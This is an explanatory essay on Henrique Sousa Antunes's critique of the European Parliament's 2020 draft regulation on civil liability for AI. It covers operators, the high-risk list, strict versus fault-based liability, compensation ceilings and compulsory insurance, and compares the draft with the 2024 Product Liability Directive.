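# Henrique Sousa Antunes's critique of the European Parliament's 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI

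## What the resolution proposed and how a claim would proceed

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution on who should pay when an AI system injures people or damages their property. The Parliament adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to its own summary. The resolution has no legal force. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU legislation, and the Parliament can request a draft under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Parliament attached a complete draft to its request, with 24 recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the rules in an EU law) and 15 articles. It wanted the draft to become a regulation, a type of EU law that binds directly in every member state.

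Henrique Sousa Antunes, an associate professor of law at Universidade Católica Portuguesa in Lisbon and coordinator of its working group on law and AI, finished a critique of the resolution on 22 November 2020, about a month after the vote. The English version, *Civil Liability Applicable to Artificial Intelligence* (Antunes, 2020), appeared first, on SSRN, an online archive for research papers. The law school announced it on 17 December (Católica, *Paper by Prof. Henrique Sousa Antunes*, 2020). The journal *Revista de Direito da Responsabilidade* published the Portuguese version, *A responsabilidade civil aplicável à inteligência artificial* (Antunes, 2021). In October 2023 the critique appeared as chapter 5 of *Tort Liability and Autonomous Systems Accidents*, edited by Phillip Morgan, under the title *Civil liability applicable to artificial intelligence* (2023) and with its original subtitle,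 "a preliminary critique". The account below follows the Portuguese text, whose introduction matches the SSRN abstract almost sentence for sentence.

In September 2022 the Commission took a different course, proposing a directive that was based on fault and deferred the question of strict liability for five years (Antunes 2023, *Non-contractual liability applicable to artificial intelligence*). The 2020 draft therefore matters as a detailed model and as the target of Antunes's critique.

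### Fault, presumed fault and strict liability

According to the European Parliament, civil liability compensates people who have suffered harm and gives everyone else a financial reason to avoid causing it. Legal systems pursue both aims with rules that differ in who must prove what.

Under fault-based liability, a customer who slips on a wet shop floor can recover damages only by proving that the shopkeeper did something blameworthy, such as mopping at the busiest hour without putting out a sign. Without that evidence, the customer bears the loss.

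A presumption of fault shifts that burden to the defendant. Suppose a roof tile falls on a parked car in a country where the law presumes that the building's owner neglected the roof. The car's owner has to show the damage and that the tile caused it. The building's owner then has to prove that the roof was properly maintained. Liability still depends on fault, so a building owner who can produce a convincing record of inspections and repairs pays nothing.

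Under strict liability, proof of having taken care is no defence. If a car's brakes fail a week after a careful service and the car hits a pedestrian, the owner must compensate the pedestrian, whatever the garage's records show. The pedestrian still has to prove the injury and its cause. The Parliament noted that many national laws already treat cars, hazardous activities and animals in roughly this way.

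The draft regulation applies strict liability to AI systems on a high-risk list and presumed fault to all others. Under either rule, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, but defendants who can show they took care escape liability only under presumed fault. Antunes traces this two-tier model to a Commission-appointed expert group that reported in late 2019, and disputes that the split is justified.

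### Finding an operator to sue

In an invented case, a city hands control of its traffic signals to an AI system. The software company that built the system continues to set its features, feed it data and provide support. The system fails and shows green to crossing streams of traffic, and ten people are injured.

The ten first need a defendant who counts as an operator. The Parliament concentrated on operators because it thought existing rules were adequate for other defendants. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 covers producers of defective goods, and national fault-based law covers outsiders such as hackers in most cases. The operator would also often be the first party a victim could identify.

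Article 3 of the draft recognises two kinds of operator. A frontend operator is any person, including a company or public body with legal personality, who exercises a degree of control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation. A backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support, and so also has a degree of control over the risk. The draft defines control broadly, as any action that influences the system's operation and thus how far it exposes third parties to risk. The city fits the first definition because it decided to use the system and benefits from managed traffic. The draft does not define "benefit", so a court would have to decide whether a purely public benefit is enough. The motorists who merely obeyed the lights are not operators.

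The company's position is harder to settle. It fits the description of a backend operator, but the draft regulation applies to backend operators only if the Product Liability Directive does not already cover their liability. In 2020 the directive's scope was in doubt, and the European Parliament asked the Commission in the same resolution to clarify whether digital content and digital services counted as products. If the directive covers the company, the ten have to sue it under the directive and prove that the product was defective. If it does not, they can sue the company under the draft regulation as a second operator, alongside the city. However, the draft regulation takes precedence over the directive when a frontend operator, or a sole operator, is also the producer, so a city that had built and run its own signalling system would be liable under the regulation.

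The European Parliament added the backend operator as a defendant late in the process. In the Parliament's draft report (2020), prepared in May 2020 by Axel Voss, a member of the Parliament, the only defendant was the "deployer", the person who decides on the use of the system, controls the associated risk, and benefits from its operation. Backend operators would have fallen under the same rules as producers. With that draft, the ten could have claimed only against the city under the regulation.

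### Whether the system is on the list

Whether the AI system is high-risk then determines which kind of liability applies. Under Article 3(c), a system is high-risk if it runs autonomously and has a significant potential to do harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". How significant that potential is depends on the severity of the possible harm, its likelihood, the degree of autonomy in decision-making, and the manner and context of use.

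The resolution separately defines an autonomous system as one that interprets input and uses pre-determined instructions without being limited to them, though its goal and its developer's design choices still constrain it. Traffic signals that adjust to traffic by rules the system has learned would probably meet this definition, but signals that change on a fixed timer would not.

"Random" refers to who gets hurt. In recital 13 the European Parliament contrasted people on a public square or in a neighbouring house, whom nobody can identify when the system starts running, with a patient who has agreed to surgery that involves AI. Victims at a road junction resemble the people on the square. The recital also lists factors for judging severity (the extent of the harm, the number of people affected, the total value of the damage, and the harm to society as a whole) and likelihood (the role of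 the algorithm in the decision, the complexity of the decision, and whether its effects are reversible).

A system that meets the definition must also be listed in an annex to count as high-risk. Article 4(2) requires the annex to contain an exhaustive list of high-risk systems and the critical sectors that use them. The Commission would review the list at least every six months, with advice from a standing technical committee, and could amend it by delegated act. This means the Commission could change the list on its own authority unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objected within two months. An amendment would take effect six months after its adoption.

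The annex is blank in the text that the Parliament adopted. It might have included traffic signals, because the list in the earlier draft report included "autonomous traffic management systems", according to a newsletter on the legal commentary website Mondaq. The draft also listed highly automated vehicles, autonomous robots and autonomous machines for cleaning public places.

In paragraph 21 of the resolution, the members asked for an exception to the list. A system that the Commission had not yet assessed should fall under strict liability if it had caused repeated incidents with serious harm. If the Commission then listed the system, the listing should apply from the first such incident. No article of the draft regulation contains this exception. The exception could have allowed the ten to benefit from accidents that happened after their own, but without it, the state of the list determines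 which liability rules apply to their claim.

### If the system is listed

The claims then fall under Article 4, which makes the operator strictly liable. The ten claimants must prove their injuries and that the signalling system caused them. The city cannot defend itself by arguing that it took every precaution or that the system acted autonomously. It can plead force majeure, an overwhelming outside event such as an earthquake. The draft does not define the term, and Antunes reads it as covering some acts of other people as well as natural events.

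On either route, the victims' own conduct also affects liability. If one of the ten was speeding through the junction, Article 10 reduces the operator's liability to that person accordingly, and removes it if that person alone is to blame. Both sides may use the data the system generated, subject to data protection law. The city could use a signal log to show how a driver behaved, and the driver could use it to show what the lights were doing.

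Operators of listed systems would also have to carry insurance, and the compensation they owe has a ceiling.

### If the system is not listed

The claims then go under Article 8. Liability depends on fault, but the operator has to disprove it, and the European Parliament allowed two ways of doing so. An operator can prove that someone or something activated the system without the operator's knowledge, although the operator had taken all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent this. Or an operator can prove due diligence, which means having done all of the following:

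- selected a suitable system for the task
- put it duly into operation
- monitored its activities
- kept it reliable by regularly installing all available updates

The city would probably choose the second way, because it switched the signals over on purpose. Under Recital 18, it would be presumed to have taken due care in selecting the system if the system was certified, and in operating it if the city could prove that it monitored the system regularly and reported irregularities to the manufacturer. The standard of care is higher for a professional operator than for a consumer. If the city's records are good, the ten lose their claim against it under the regulation. The same records would not have helped the city if the system had been on the list.

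If the company is an operator, it has to present its own defence. The four duties suit a buyer better than a firm that writes the updates, and it is unclear how a court would apply "selecting a suitable AI-system" to the firm that built the system.

The operator of an unlisted system still bears some risks. As with a listed system, the operator can rely on force majeure as a defence, but not on the fact that the harm came from the system's autonomous activity. If a hacker altered the signals and cannot be traced or has no money, the operator pays. The producer must cooperate with the operator and the victims and give them information, to an extent that depends on the significance of the claim.

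### Deadlines and sharing the bill

Article 7 gives victims of bodily harm 30 years from the date of the harm to bring a strict liability claim. For property damage, the limit is 10 years from the damage or 30 years from the operation of the system that caused it, whichever ends first. Fault claims have no European deadline. Under Article 9, the law of the member state where the harm occurred determines the time limit, as well as the amount and extent of compensation. If the Commission had not listed a system, two cities in different countries could therefore face quite different claims over identical accidents involving that system.

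If the city and the company are both operators, they are jointly and severally liable, so each of the ten can demand full compensation from either of them without working out who contributed what. Once the city has paid a victim in full, it can recover from the company in proportion to the degree of control each had over the risk. If the company had 70 per cent of the control, the city is entitled to recover 70 per cent of what it paid, but if the company has gone bankrupt, the city bears the shortfall. If the system was defective, the city can also seek redress from the producer under the Product Liability Directive and national law.

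### The premises Antunes finds in the text

Antunes begins the critique by identifying five premises the Parliament relied on when it drew up these rules. He spends much of the later argument assessing the rules against those premises.

First, the European Parliament named features of AI systems that strain existing liability law: opacity, the number of people involved in a system, connections to other systems, dependence on outside data, vulnerability to cyberattack, and growing autonomy. Any of these can make it very expensive, or impossible, to find out who controlled the risk or which piece of code or data caused the damage.

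The second premise is that an operator controls the risk of an AI system much as a car's owner controls the risk of the car. The Parliament gave this as its reason for making operators liable. The next premise is consistency with the liability of producers. The Parliament described the new regulation and the Product Liability Directive as two pillars of one framework and wanted them closely coordinated "in terms of substance as well as approach".

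The fourth is proportionality. Liability should protect victims without stifling a technology that stands to benefit the public. The members were thinking above all of small firms and start-ups, whose role in the European economy, they wrote, "justifies a strictly proportionate approach". The fifth is that a workable insurance market for operators must develop. Insurers had few past claims on which to base prices, and the Parliament did not want uncertainty about the risks to push premiums so high that they obstructed research and innovation.

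## Choosing between strict and fault-based liability

Antunes mainly objects that these premises lead to strict liability for AI systems in general, while the Parliament reserved it for a few. As he understands it, strict liability attaches to activities that make harm more likely or more serious than it is in everyday life. The law does not then grade those activities by how dangerous each is. Cars, hazardous activities and animals are the usual examples.

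### The danger that AI systems share

According to Antunes, the Parliament had already conceded that AI belongs in this group. In recital 2 of the draft regulation, it accepted that any new product may malfunction even after testing, and in recital 3 it added the difficulties specific to AI. Several of those difficulties depend little on how dangerous a system's task is. A stock-control program and a driverless bus can both rely on outside data, connect to other systems and be open to attack, so the operator of either can lose control without doing anything wrong. Antunes sees that loss of control as the risk itself. Its sources occur across AI systems generally, so he thinks the reason for strict liability applies to them generally.

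Antunes grants that more autonomy means less control, and that labeling a system high-risk requires assessing the harm it could cause. But he objects to making strict liability depend on both autonomy and the potential for harm. Under the draft, strict liability does not apply to non-autonomous systems or to autonomous systems with less potential for harm. He therefore calls the two-tier model a relaxation of strict liability.

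The relaxation looked large in 2020 because the European Parliament, in paragraph 24 of the resolution, described high-risk systems as "currently still very rare", since they presuppose a high degree of autonomous decision-making. Antunes's conclusion that fault would govern most cases for the time being was a fair reading of the text, but the point about rarity is now out of date. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm. The autonomy requirement alone now excludes far fewer systems from strict liability, though a system would still need a significant potential for random harm and a place on the Commission's list.

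Those other conditions can exclude systems that threaten grave harm, because severity is only one factor in the definition of high risk. Recital 3 mentions biased decisions about health insurance, credit and jobs. Antunes calls it a paradox that compensation should depend on fault when the Parliament itself thought the activity capable of serious harm. In surgery, for example, harm to a consenting patient is not "random" in the Parliament's sense, but a mistake could be fatal, and consent does not help anyone prove what went wrong inside the software.

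### Cars and products

The Parliament justified operators' liability by comparing their control to that of a car owner, and Antunes builds on this comparison. The danger of driving varies greatly with the vehicle's size and age, the purpose and location of the trip, and the driver's age, experience and skill. Legislators still apply one strict regime to all driving, without a separate fault rule for lower-risk cases such as careful drivers of small cars on quiet roads.

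The comparison with cars proves less than Antunes needs. The law treats all cars alike, but only after legislators singled out motor traffic as unusually dangerous. In many countries, a cyclist who hits a pedestrian is liable only if at fault. The Parliament proposed a similar approach for AI, in which legislators would choose the dangerous types of system and treat everyone who operates one of them alike. "AI system" is also a much broader category than "car", since the resolution includes even "simple statistics" among AI technologies. A closer counterpart to "car" would be a single entry on the high-risk list, such as autonomous traffic management. To treat all AI as one dangerous activity, Antunes has to rely on the features that AI systems share, and the car comparison adds little to that argument.

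His comparison with producers is stronger. Since 1985, producers have been strictly liable for defects in almost any movable goods, from garden chairs to chainsaws. Antunes attributes this to the combination of new products and industrial-scale production. He quotes João Calvão da Silva, a Portuguese scholar of product liability, who described how automation, specialisation and the mingling of people and machines lead to inevitable defects that nobody can trace to a culprit. Digital technology has the same traits to a greater degree. Antunes argues that if these traits justified one strict regime for factory goods, their greater presence in digital technology cannot justify a milder regime for AI.

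A producer's strict liability is narrower than an operator's under Article 4 of the draft. A producer pays only if the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. A chainsaw is not defective merely because it can cut its user. The defect requirement therefore excludes some harms from strict liability, whereas the draft relies on its high-risk list to limit the rule's scope. Article 4 has no defect requirement, so once the victim proves that the system caused the harm, the operator pays even if the system worked as well as any system could. Extending that rule to all AI would go well beyond the 1985 model. It would also conflict with Antunes's own remark that there is no reason in the abstract to burden operators more heavily than producers. He does not propose a strict rule for operators that applies only when a system is less safe than people can expect,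 which would have avoided the conflict.

Antunes also relies on the Parliament's principle that victims should have the same protection whether or not AI was involved. This supports his argument where strict liability already covers the conventional equivalent, as it does for cars. Even there, the loss of protection would be limited, because recital 17 leaves stricter national laws in force for unlisted systems. Where victims of the conventional equivalent have to prove fault, the principle weakens his argument. For example, a heating controller might fail and cause a burst pipe that floods the flat below, in a country where the neighbour has to prove carelessness. If the law imposed strict liability only on controllers that use AI, the neighbour's rights would depend on whether the owner had bought one of those.

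### The appeal to small firms

The Parliament responded by appealing to proportionality. It wanted to spare small firms, and it thought AI systems and their risks were too varied for a single solution. Antunes accepts the principle but thinks the Parliament used it mainly to protect an emerging industry. He thinks a proportionate rule must also fit the way the law treats comparable risks and respect the EU's promise to make AI worthy of public trust. The draft partly supports him, since the same recital that defends small firms also says victims need full compensation.

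A simpler objection to the Parliament's reasoning is that the tiers depend on the type of system, not the size of the firm. A multinational with unlisted recruitment software would benefit from the fault rule, while a two-person company with a listed drone would face strict liability. If the worry is that a small firm could not survive a large claim, insurance or a limit on damages would address it more directly.

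Antunes adds that a scheme outside ordinary liability could guarantee payment to victims of high-risk systems without weakening the protection of everyone else. This alternative also treats high-risk systems separately, so he objects less to that distinction than to making victims of lower-risk systems rely on fault-based liability.

### How far Article 8 depends on fault

Antunes argues that Article 8, which governs unlisted systems, creates a hybrid rule despite having "Fault-based liability" in its title. The clearest evidence is Article 8(3), which makes the operator pay for harm caused by an untraceable or penniless hacker, however good the operator's security was. The operator is therefore strictly liable for someone else's act. The European Parliament came close to saying so in paragraph 9, where it described such cases as needing liability rules in addition to national fault-based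 law.

Antunes takes the force majeure defence in Article 8 as another borrowing from strict liability. A pure fault rule hardly needs the defence, because an operator overwhelmed by an earthquake is not at fault anyway. On his broad reading, force majeure includes acts of other people that nobody could foresee or resist, so an exceptional cyberattack would excuse the operator of a listed system. Article 8(3) would still make the operator of an unlisted system pay if the attacker could not be traced. The supposedly milder tier would then be the harsher one, which suggests either that his reading is too broad or that the Parliament did not coordinate the two articles.

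Antunes explains that a presumption of fault usually comes with a presumption that the fault caused the harm. Defendants can then avoid liability by proving either that they took care or that the harm would have happened even if they had. Article 8(2) prevents operators from escaping liability by arguing that the system's autonomous activity caused the harm. According to Antunes, this removes the second defence in such cases, making the presumption of causation irrebuttable for operators who cannot prove that they took care.

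Suppose the city with the AI traffic signals skipped an update that changed only the layout of the engineers' screens, and the signals then failed for an unrelated reason. On Antunes's reading of Article 8, the city would be liable even though, under an ordinary presumption of fault, it could avoid liability by proving that the update would have made no difference.

The wording supports this result better than it supports the explanation. Article 8 does not presume causation. The victim must show that an activity, device or process driven by the AI system caused the harm, and recital 17 grants only a presumption of fault. The sentence about autonomy rules out the excuse that the system acted by itself, but the city argues that its own lapse changed nothing. The city's main obstacle is the list of defences. An operator must prove that the harm arose "without his or her fault, relying on either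 of the following grounds", and the diligence ground requires the operator to have performed every listed duty, including regularly installing "all available updates". A city that skipped an update may fail that test even if the update was irrelevant to the harm.

A court that read the list strictly would reach the outcome Antunes describes, whether or not autonomy played any part. A more lenient court could hold that the damage is still "without fault" if the lapse did not cause it, or that an operator who misses one update still installs updates "regularly". The irrebuttable presumption is therefore a plausible inference about how Article 8 would work, but the Parliament did not write one into the text.

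This analysis partly supports and partly weakens Antunes's argument. It shows that the Parliament was willing to make operators of ordinary systems bear some of the risk of autonomy. But the closer Article 8 comes to strict liability, the less the Parliament relaxed the rules by choosing fault-based liability for those operators. The tiers still differ sharply. If an operator has done everything required, no hacker was involved, and the system injures someone for reasons nobody can explain, the victim has a claim under Article 4 but not under Article 8.

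### The case for tiers

The two-tier model comes from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The group worried that people harmed by new technology might receive less compensation than people harmed by human conduct or conventional machines in an equivalent situation. It wanted similar rules for comparable risks, and thought the risks of digital technology vary too widely for a single rule. It considered strict liability appropriate for technology that people operate outside private settings and that may typically cause significant harm. Other operators would have duties to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it.

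In a passage that Bertolini (2020) quotes and criticises in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, the group named its main candidates for strict liability as vehicles, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed. These did not include smart home appliances or stationary surgical and industrial robots. Such robots put few people at risk, and other rules, including contracts, already protect those people.

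Antunes's charge that the Parliament weakened strict liability is more convincing against the draft regulation than against the model behind it, which came from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Unlike the Parliament, the group did not make autonomy a condition of strict liability, so a heavy delivery robot that followed fixed instructions could still have qualified. The group also proposed that when an autonomous system does the work of a human assistant, the operator should be liable for it as an employer is liable for the assistant under national law. Article 8 of the draft regulation has no equivalent. The Parliament was more generous to victims in one respect, because it presumed fault in every case. The group would have shifted the burden of proof only in particular situations, such as when proving fault was disproportionately difficult or expensive, the defendant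 had broken relevant safety rules, or logged data was missing or withheld.

Antunes acknowledges that the model has academic support, citing 2019 essays by the legal scholars Ernst Karner and Gerald Spindler. The European Parliament added a practical reason in recital 6, which says that the vast majority of AI systems perform trivial tasks with little or no risk to society, and that many are not very different from other software. This is a good objection to extending Article 4 to every AI system, but not to a strict rule that requires a defect. A defender of Antunes could reply that strict liability for harmless things costs little because they rarely lead to claims. That is true for makers of paper clips, but they are liable only for defective ones. Under a universal Article 4, someone whose robot vacuum cleaner tripped a visitor would have to pay even if the machine had worked perfectly.

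Bertolini, a private law scholar in Pisa, rejected the division between high and low risk in a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, completed three months before the vote. He argued that "significant harm" has no threshold of amount or frequency, so a technology is high-risk whenever policymakers decide to regulate it as such, and that nobody has the data to estimate the risks of new systems in advance. He also disputed that greater potential harm calls for stricter liability, because people with very large losses have reason to sue even when fault is hard to prove, while people with small losses tend to give up if the case looks complicated. On this view, small claims may most need a simpler rule.

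Bertolini proposes instead to make rules for one class of application at a time. Under each rule, the party best placed to identify, control and manage the risk would be strictly liable and could then recover from others. Drones and driverless cars both operate in public and might both count as high-risk, but Bertolini suggests holding the operator liable for drones and the owner or producer liable for cars. Strict liability need not hold back innovation, since buyers may trust a product more readily if they know they will be compensated.

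Antunes and Bertolini reject the same division for incompatible reasons. Antunes argues that AI systems have enough in common to justify one regime. Bertolini denies that AI has any unifying trait that liability law could use, and mentions a self-learning toothbrush as an AI product that raises no social concern. Bertolini's argument is stronger on this point. Shared features such as connectivity may explain why fault is hard to prove, but they are a poor measure of how much danger an operator creates, and existing strict liability for cars and animals depends on that danger. Antunes is more convincing when he shows that the Parliament did not follow its own reasoning, particularly when it left some systems that could cause serious harm under the fault rule.

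### Producers under the 2024 directive

Antunes predicted that if the EU extended producers' strict liability to digital content and services, it could not divide that liability by level of risk. He argued that victims should not lose rights they had already acquired. Later law has tested this prediction.

The extension came in the new Product Liability Directive of 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and now covers AI and other software, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. It has no separate fault regime for low-risk AI, so the maker of a photo-editing app is liable on the same basis as the maker of software for a driverless car. Manufacturers can also be liable after the sale for a faulty update or a missing security update, for as long as they control the software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A company that sells an AI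 agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

Antunes was right about the outcome, but it gives less support to his reasoning. The EU was extending a regime that had never distinguished products by danger, and it could have kept that design without accepting any ban on reducing victims' rights. The directive also still requires a defect, whereas operators can be liable for systems that are not defective, so a uniform rule for producers does not settle whether operators should have one too.

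The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while products already on the market stay under the old rules. The original text gave the cutoff as 9 December, which Baird (2026) describes as a typing error that the EU has since corrected.

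Many states were behind schedule in transposing the new Product Liability Directive. In September 2026 Baird counted three that had finished and twelve more with draft laws. Januschewsky reported that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Delay matters because a victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) also found that the national drafts differ on how much evidence companies must disclose and on the development risk defence, which excuses a producer if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. The same AI product could therefore expose its maker to stricter liability in one country than in another, even though the directive does not grade products by risk.

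The EU still has no equivalent regime for operators. The Commission has withdrawn its 2022 proposal on AI liability, and in October 2026 EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

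## Deciding which harm is compensated, up to what amount and with what insurance

Even when an operator is liable, the draft regulation limits which harm is compensated and, for high-risk systems, how much the operator owes. Article 2 covers harm to a person's life, health or physical integrity, and damage to a person's or company's property. It also covers "significant immaterial harm", but only if it results in "a verifiable economic loss". Antunes traces this approach to German law, which lists the interests it protects instead of allowing a claim for every wrongful loss. A café that loses a day's trade because police close the road after a crash would recover nothing, since the crash harmed none of its protected interests.

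### Immaterial harm without a financial loss

In recital 16, the European Parliament explained what it meant by significant immaterial harm. The victim must suffer considerable detriment, an objective and demonstrable impairment of personal interests, and an economic loss, which a court could calculate from, for example, the victim's average past revenue. Antunes thinks the category includes violations of personality rights, which protect interests such as dignity and privacy, and harm to intangible goods such as data.

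Suppose a camera system in a shopping centre mistakes a retired teacher for a known thief and tracks her on every visit for three months. Guards follow her and she feels humiliated, but she loses no income. Under the draft, she has no claim unless a court treats her distress as harm to her health. A self-employed courier who lost a contract because of the same mistake might have a claim. Yet in recital 3, the Parliament gave tracking people against their will as an example of severe harm.

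Antunes first objects that the rule is inconsistent. The draft selects interests for protection because they matter in themselves, but then makes the protection of dignity and privacy depend on the financial loss a violation causes. A broken arm counts as an injury whether or not it causes financial loss. The reference to past revenue adds to the problem, because a person with high earnings can show a loss more easily than a pensioner who suffered the same intrusion.

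He also objects that the rule departs from European legal tradition. He cites Article 10:301 of the *Principles of European Tort Law*, a set of model rules that a group of legal scholars published in 2005. Under this article, the violation of an interest may justify compensation for non-pecuniary damage, meaning losses without a market price, such as suffering. The article specifically mentions injury to human dignity, liberty and other personality rights, and does not require a financial loss. Antunes concludes that the Parliament's restriction of access to justice is unacceptable.

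The appeal to tradition is weaker than the charge of inconsistency. The *Principles* are not law, and Article 10:301 permits compensation without requiring it. In their 2022 *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues also "strongly" advised against the Parliament's formula because it mixes concepts that national laws keep apart. But they thought the EU should leave national rules on non-pecuniary harm alone because those rules differ so much, and they wanted separate rules for cases such as biased recruitment software. If they are right, European legislators have no common tradition to write into a regulation.

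The Parliament was not sure of its formula either. It asked the Commission to study the law of every member state and assess whether an AI regulation needed to cover immaterial harm at all.

The retired teacher could presumably still sue under national law, since the regulation does not cover harm outside Article 2. But she would lose the regulation's presumption of fault, or its strict liability if the camera system was on the high-risk list. If her country's law did not offer similar help, she would have to prove that someone was careless in running software she cannot inspect.

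### A mistranslation, and what it reveals about pain

The Portuguese version of the resolution translates "immaterial harm" as *danos não patrimoniais*, the legal term for non-pecuniary losses. Antunes calls this choice unfortunate because it confuses the violation of a right with the losses that follow. A broken leg, for example, violates physical integrity, and the resulting losses may be pecuniary, like a hospital bill, or non-pecuniary, like pain.

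The translation names one of the protected interests after a type of loss, non-pecuniary loss. Readers could conclude that non-pecuniary losses are compensated only in that category, so that a pedestrian could not claim for the pain of a broken leg, or a family for the sentimental value of a destroyed heirloom. It also makes compensation for non-pecuniary losses depend on a financial loss, which leaves the category with little purpose.

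Part of the problem that Antunes finds in the translation also exists in the English original, which uses clearer terms but does not clearly provide compensation for pain. Under Article 6, the operator of a high-risk system must pay for an injured person's medical treatment, lost earnings and any increased needs. After a death, the operator also owes funeral costs and maintenance for people the victim had a legal duty to support. The article mentions neither pain nor grief. A court might add pain after a non-fatal injury, because compensation "shall include" the listed items. The wording on deaths leaves less room, since compensation "shall be calculated based on" the listed costs.

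### Ceilings on compensation

Article 5 caps what the operator of a high-risk system has to pay at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or immaterial harm, even if one operation of the system damages several of a victim's belongings. Article 6 refers to the lower limit for non-fatal injuries, but this looks like a drafting error, because Article 5 places them under the higher one.

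The draft regulation also sets a €500 minimum for claims over property damage or immaterial harm, but only if the victim also has a contractual claim against the operator. If a high-risk delivery robot crushes a €300 bicycle, a passer-by can claim the €300 under the regulation, while a customer with a contractual claim against the delivery company has to rely on the contract. The Parliament put the figure in square brackets and asked the Commission to revise it. Antunes remarks that the Parliament was going against the trend, since scholars were already calling for the EU to abolish a similar minimum in product liability law. The draft's minimum is less harmful, because every victim it excludes has a contractual claim.

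The ceilings matter most when one accident has many victims. Under Article 5(2), all the people harmed by the same operation of the same system share the maximum. If their combined compensation exceeds it, each person's amount shrinks in the same proportion:

payment = the victim's own compensation × (ceiling ÷ combined compensation)

Suppose the city's AI traffic signals are on the high-risk list and each of the ten people injured at the junction has losses of €600,000. Their losses total €6 million, but the ceiling is €2 million, so each receives a third of their losses, or €200,000. With twenty such victims, each would receive €100,000.

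If the signals are not on the list, Article 9 leaves the amount of compensation to national law. In a country without a ceiling, the ten could recover the full €600,000 each if the city failed to prove it had taken care. Strict liability would give them a more certain claim, but only to a third of their losses. Leaving aside legal costs and the city's ability to pay, they could expect more money on average under the fault rule if their chance of winning was better than one in three. Antunes does not make this comparison, but it follows from the two articles.

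A single victim with the same losses would be far below the ceiling and better off if the system was listed. The advantage of strict liability therefore shrinks as the number of victims grows. The ten victims could try to recover their remaining losses from the producer if the signals were defective. It is less clear whether they could bring an ordinary fault claim against the city for the rest, because Article 2(3) preserves claims under contracts and several branches of law but does not mention general fault-based liability.

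### Raising the ceiling with the number of victims

Antunes objects that the compensation ceilings do not fit the Parliament's own idea of high risk. Whether a system is listed as high-risk depends partly on how many people it could affect and how much it could harm society as a whole, but the Parliament set the ceilings with individual injuries in mind. He gives the example of cyberattacks on systems that control road or air traffic, or that supply essential services such as water, electricity and health care. Such an attack could injure hundreds of people, who would have to share an amount meant for one person.

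The Parliament's explanation supports his objection. In recital 16, it justified a much lower ceiling than the one in product liability law by saying that the regulation concerns harm to "a single person resulting from a single operation". But Article 5(2) applies that ceiling to the total compensation for everyone harmed by the same operation. The recital could justify a limit of €2 million for each victim, but it does not explain why ten victims should share that amount. For losses far above the maximum, the Parliament suggested only that member states might set up temporary funds.

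Antunes tentatively proposes graduated ceilings on compensation that would depend on a system's foreseeable impact, measured by the number of people injured. His model is Article 508 of the Portuguese Civil Code, which sets different maximum amounts for road accidents according to whether the vehicle provides individual or collective transport. A bus can injure more people at once than a private car, so its maximum is higher.

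Antunes gives no figures and does not say exactly how the number of victims would affect the limit. It could be a fixed ceiling for each type of system, which is closer to the Portuguese model. If the ceiling for traffic management were €20 million, the ten victims would be compensated in full, but a hundred victims with the same losses would have €60 million in claims and would again receive only a third. The ceiling could instead rise with each actual victim. That would protect people in very large accidents, but the operator's insurer could not know its maximum loss in advance.

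The draft could easily have set a fixed ceiling for each type of high-risk system, because the Commission already had to list these systems by type. Such ceilings would correct the mismatch Antunes identifies and keep the operator's liability predictable, though they would not guarantee full compensation.

### The limits that product liability law has dropped

The draft's ceilings followed a precedent in the 1985 Product Liability Directive. Article 16 allowed member states to limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. The limit had to be at least 70 million ECU, the accounting unit that the euro replaced. Article 9 excluded property damage below 500 ECU, whether or not the victim had a contract with the producer.

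The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) repealed the 1985 rules and dropped both the ceiling and the minimum. In his 2023 paper on the Commission's proposal, Antunes had welcomed the removal of the ceiling and the clearer protection against psychological harm. The old limits will still affect claims over products already on the market.

If the EU now adopted the 2020 draft unchanged, operators and producers would face different limits on liability. If the company that makes the traffic signals were liable for a defect under the new directive, it would owe the ten victims their full €6 million, while the city, as the operator of a high-risk system, would owe at most €2 million. This is hard to reconcile with the Parliament's aim of coordinating the two regimes.

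Ceilings for operators may still be necessary despite the change. The best argument for the Parliament's ceilings is that operators would have to buy insurance, whereas the new directive does not require producers to buy it.

### Compulsory insurance

Article 4(4) requires the frontend operator of a high-risk system to insure the system's operation, and the backend operator to insure its own services. Each policy must adequately cover the compensation that the regulation provides for. Existing compulsory insurance or a company's own insurance fund is enough if it covers those amounts. Operators of unlisted systems have no such duty.

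The Parliament modelled this requirement on motor insurance, which EU law already makes compulsory so that an accident victim does not depend on the driver's savings. But motor insurers can estimate the cost of future accidents from long records of past ones, and no such records existed for AI. The Parliament feared that, without intervention, the market would offer uniform policies at excessive prices, and that operators would choose the cheapest policy over the best cover. It therefore asked the Commission to work with insurers on better data and new types of policy. Under Article 14, the Commission would also report every three years on accidents, claims and the compensation paid by insurers, which would gradually provide the data that insurers lacked.

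Until insurers can estimate how often a system will fail, a ceiling at least lets them calculate the most they would have to pay for one failure. Antunes accepts that maximum amounts are a natural part of compulsory insurance, but he objects that the Parliament set them too low, sacrificing the victims of large accidents to attract insurers. The draft does not estimate what cover with a higher ceiling would cost, so it is impossible to tell how low the ceilings had to be.

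### Whether insurers will cover AI

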